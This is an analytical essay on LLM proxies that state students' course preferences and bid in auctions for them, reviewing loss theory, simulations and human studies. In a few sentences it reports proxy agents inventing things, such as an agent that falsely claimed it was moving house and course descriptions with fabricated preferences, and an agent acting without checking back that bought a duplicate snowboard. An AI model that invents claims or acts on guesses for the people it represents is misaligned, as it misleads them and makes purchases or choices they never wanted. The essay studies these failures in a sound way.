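The proof relies on a result from *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) about symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if the losses for the two possible answers always add up to the same number C, whatever the model predicts. Suppose L is the loss for the correct answer, so C − L is the loss for the wrong one. If the proxy is right with probability a, the expected loss is

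a × L + (1 − a) × (C − L) = (2a − 1) × L + (1 − a) × C.

The last term doesn't depend on the model. If a is above one half, the number multiplying L is positive, so the model that minimises the loss with perfect answers also minimises it with unreliable ones.

This argument doesn't cover the loss the researchers used. Generalised cross-entropy is symmetric only when q is 1. With q = 0.3, the losses for the two possible answers add up to 1.25 when the model gives both answers equal probability, and to nearly 3.33 when it gives one of them a probability close to 1. For q below 1, Zhang and Sabuncu prove only that the harm from wrong answers is bounded.

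The proof also assumes that every question has the same chance of a wrong answer, on the grounds that there are only two possible answers. But a proxy can be right 95% of the time on easy comparisons and 55% of the time on close ones. If the error rate varies, the 2014 result also requires a model with zero loss on perfect answers. MLCM's models can't reach zero loss, because the Bradley–Terry formula never gives a probability of exactly 1.

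If the proxy answered the same question many times with independent errors, the loss with q = 0.3 would be lowest when the model gave the better schedule a probability of 0.79 at 72% accuracy, or 0.57 at 55% accuracy. Both are above one half, so the model would at least put this pair in the right order.

But the program has only about 300 answers, nearly all to different questions. To see how much accuracy matters in practice, the researchers replaced the LLM with a program that answered correctly with a fixed probability, and ran 1,000 simulations at each accuracy level. The last column gives the most information that 300 such answers can contain.

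| Accuracy | Average value (form = 100) | Runs in which the student gained | Information in 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 126.5 | 84.5% | 36 bits |
| 65% | 118.0 | 71.9% | 20 bits |
| 60% | 104.3 | 52.9% | 9 bits |
| 55% | 85.8 | 26.1% | 2 bits |

At 55%, the theorem's condition holds, but using the proxy gave the average student a schedule worth only 85.8% of the one she would have gotten from the form alone. Nearly three in four students were worse off.

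The theorem describes average loss over unlimited data. With 300 answers at 55% accuracy, about 165 are right and 135 are wrong. Together they contain no more information than two perfect answers, but training still adjusts the model to fit all 300. The form has no direct influence at this stage, so random errors gradually overwrite what the model learned from it. The mechanism then picks the schedule with the highest prediction, which the errors have often inflated.

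A more realistic threshold is the accuracy of the model the answers are meant to correct. The form-trained model orders 56–63% of pairs correctly, so answers that are right 55% of the time are less reliable than the predictions they replace. If the results change steadily between 55% and 60% accuracy, the proxy starts to help at about 59%. More cautious training might lower that figure, because the researchers kept the settings they had tuned for answers that were about 72% accurate.

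### Are the mistakes independent?

The simulated proxy made each mistake independently, so its errors partly cancelled out, but an LLM's errors may not. If a student forgets to mention in their description that two courses complement each other, the LLM can undervalue every schedule that contains both. Asking 300 questions instead of 100 would only repeat the mistake, because all the answers come from the same description.

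The researchers justify their assumption by showing that the proxy's accuracy stays about the same from the first question to the last. But an LLM that always overlooked the same pair of courses could also have a steady error rate.

The results suggest that an LLM's mistakes do more harm than independent ones. Independent errors at 70% accuracy gave an average value of 126.5, while the real proxy gave only 119.3 with slightly higher accuracy. With 180-word descriptions, the proxy was still 71.7% accurate but gave 110.4, a gap too large to attribute to chance. With 80-word descriptions, it was 68% accurate and gave 106.5, while independent errors at 65% accuracy gave 118.0.

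The exception is the proxy without written reasoning, which was right 59.6% of the time and reached 103.3, about the same as independent errors at 60% accuracy. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a proxy will help. A school would also need to know which preferences the proxy gets wrong, and whether it gets them wrong every time.

### A proxy that asks questions

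*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes another design, for combinatorial auctions, in which the proxy can talk to the bidder it represents. Each proxy keeps a list of bundles with values, and gives any other bundle the value of the most valuable listed bundle inside it. The auctioneer computes an allocation and prices from these lists. If a bidder isn't satisfied, her proxy finds out more and updates its list, and the auction repeats until everyone is satisfied.

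The baseline was a proxy without an LLM, based on the 2004 work by Lahaie and Parkes. When a bidder rejects an offer, the proxy asks which bundle she would prefer and what it is worth to her, then removes items one at a time to see which ones affect the value. Suppose she names a tablet, a stylus and headphones, worth $300 to her. If the bundle is still worth $300 without the headphones but less without the tablet or the stylus, the proxy adds "tablet and stylus, $300" to the list. This method eventually learns her values exactly, but it asks a lot of questions.

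Huang and colleagues added an LLM in stages and counted how many interactions with each bidder it took to reach 75% of the highest possible total value.

| Proxy | Interactions to reach 75% |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 |
| LLM chooses which question to ask | about 10 |
| LLM also estimates the values of bundles it hasn't asked about | 4 |
| LLM also starts with an open question | 2 |

Most of the reduction in interactions came from the estimates, which the proxy multiplied by 0.75 to reduce the risk of bidding more than a bundle was worth to the bidder. The open question, which the LLM wrote itself, then halved the number of interactions. But answering an open question in a paragraph probably takes more effort than giving one number, so the bidder's work may not have fallen fivefold along with the number of interactions.

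A target of 75% is also low compared with other auction research. To go beyond it, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that uses the LLM for the first ten rounds and then switches to the baseline method, gradually phasing out the LLM's estimates. The hybrid was more accurate than the baseline early on, but took about ten more interactions to learn a bidder's values exactly.

The tests were small, with six items and three bidders in each auction and 27 bidders in all. The same LLM, GPT-4o mini, played both the bidders and their proxies, which may have made the bidders unusually easy for the proxies to interpret. Huang and colleagues checked that a Google LLM gave similar values when it played the bidders, but they left tests with people to future work.

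### Tests with real people

As of December 2026, the LLMs in both studies are several generations old. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini date from 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like calling the same two courses both complements and substitutes. In a small pilot, Soumalias and colleagues got more than 80% accuracy from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, but stopped because it cost too much, with each student requiring about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and nearly as many of output. No model can recover a preference that the student left out and that nothing else in her description suggests.

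*AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) reports the largest relevant test with people. They recruited 781 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each person described the kinds of task they liked and ranked 50 tasks. An LLM then used the description to estimate the person's utility for each task, on a scale from 0 to 1. A utility of 0.7, for example, means that the person would find getting the task for certain as good as a 70% chance of their favourite task and a 30% chance of the least suitable one.

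The researchers used three methods to assign tasks in simulated markets of 50 people.

- **A market with artificial money.** This older relative of A-CEEI used the LLM's utilities.
- **Random serial dictatorship.** The computer chose for each person from their own ranking.
- **A single application.** Each person applied for one task and risked getting nothing if others chose it too.

Two days later, 704 people returned and chose among the tasks that the three methods had given them, without knowing which was which. When few people wanted the same tasks, about 45% chose the task from the single application and about 35% the one from the dictatorship, leaving roughly 20% for the LLM-based market. When many people wanted the same tasks, the LLM-based market did much better, but the dictatorship, which used people's own rankings, was the most popular. The abstract's claim that people preferred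 the LLM's matches over simpler alternatives under heavy competition is therefore too strong.

The experiment also changed both the allocation method and the source of the preferences at once, so it can't show how much the LLM contributed. The researchers helped the LLM by giving it each person's favourite task from the ranking. Each person received only one task, so there were no complements or substitutes to describe.

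Still, the study is useful evidence of how much people write and rank. The four descriptions it prints run to roughly 80 to 100 words each, close to the shortest ones in the course simulations, for which the proxy brought no clear gain. People also left much of their rankings unfinished, sorting their favourites but leaving many other tasks near their random starting positions. MBA students did the same, to a lesser degree, when they ranked 31 companies for a semester-long project, even though they had real stakes and days to think. A good way of using short descriptions would therefore be valuable.

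Newer studies of LLM agents often avoid this difficulty by assigning the agent its preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, gives agents on one side of the market complete rankings of five options. None of these studies gives real students a proxy and tests whether they prefer the schedules it produces.

### Omitted and invented preferences

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how a proxy can act on an incomplete account of what someone wants. In this pilot, Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each, then bought and sold belongings for them without checking back. The agents made 186 deals, and most participants said they would do it again. But one agent, which had judged a participant's taste correctly without the information that he didn't need a second snowboard, bought him the same model he already owned.

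A course proxy could make the same mistake with a student who describes her love of finance but forgets to say that one finance course is enough. The template makes this worse by making the proxy pick one of the schedules, so a guess looks just like an answer that her description supports. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests prompts that let an LLM reply that it can't decide. If the proxy could reply this way, the program could skip the question or ask the student. Her answers to a few questions about what she left out might be more useful than hundreds of the proxy's guesses.

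Proxies can also make things up. In the Anthropic pilot, one agent told another that it had been busy moving into a new home. The simulated course descriptions contain similar slips. In one, a statement that Courses 3 and 13 overlap is followed by a warning against adding Courses 2 and 10 to them, with no earlier mention that those overlap too. In another, the token budget appears as a worry about money.

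Students could catch some invented preferences if the program showed them what it had inferred. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tests this in two experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. In one condition, the program states three inferred preferences in plain language, and the person confirms or removes each. A student could check a short list of statements like "you prefer morning classes" in a minute, but not 300 comparisons.

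Another safeguard is to treat the LLM's reading of a description as a rough first guess. Eichelbeck (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, used an LLM interview to prepare for comparison questions about rental homes. Letting the LLM set a person's preference weights directly gave worse results than starting everyone from the same point, but treating its judgements as uncertain gave better results. For MLCM, this suggests using the description to improve the initial model and then letting the student answer ten comparisons herself. Soumalias and colleagues didn't test that combination.

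### Who answers for a proxy's mistake

In the simulations, proxies left a quarter of students with worse schedules, and a real student might never find out. Anthropic's pilot randomly assigned each person a strong or a weak model in two of its four parallel markets. The strong model sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, but people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

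The mistakes may also hurt some students more than others. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote instructions for LLM negotiators. The writers' personalities affected how the agents behaved, and results varied more. Students who write clearly and at length could get better schedules than classmates who want a course just as much. If a whole class uses the same LLM, one flaw can affect everyone. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes this point about companies: delegating many deals spreads systematic errors along with the gains.

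In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make more market designs practical by making people's preferences easier to learn, but also to create new problems for regulators. Anthropic says legal and policy frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf don't yet exist. A university could set its own rules for course allocation. It chooses the LLM, the template and the number of questions, so it would be unfair to hold a student responsible for an answer she never saw.

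Mistakes are hard to correct after the allocation because someone else now has the seat she should have had. The university could keep the proxy's written reasoning for appeals, but it would be better to give students a final choice between the form's schedule and the model's, as with MLCM.
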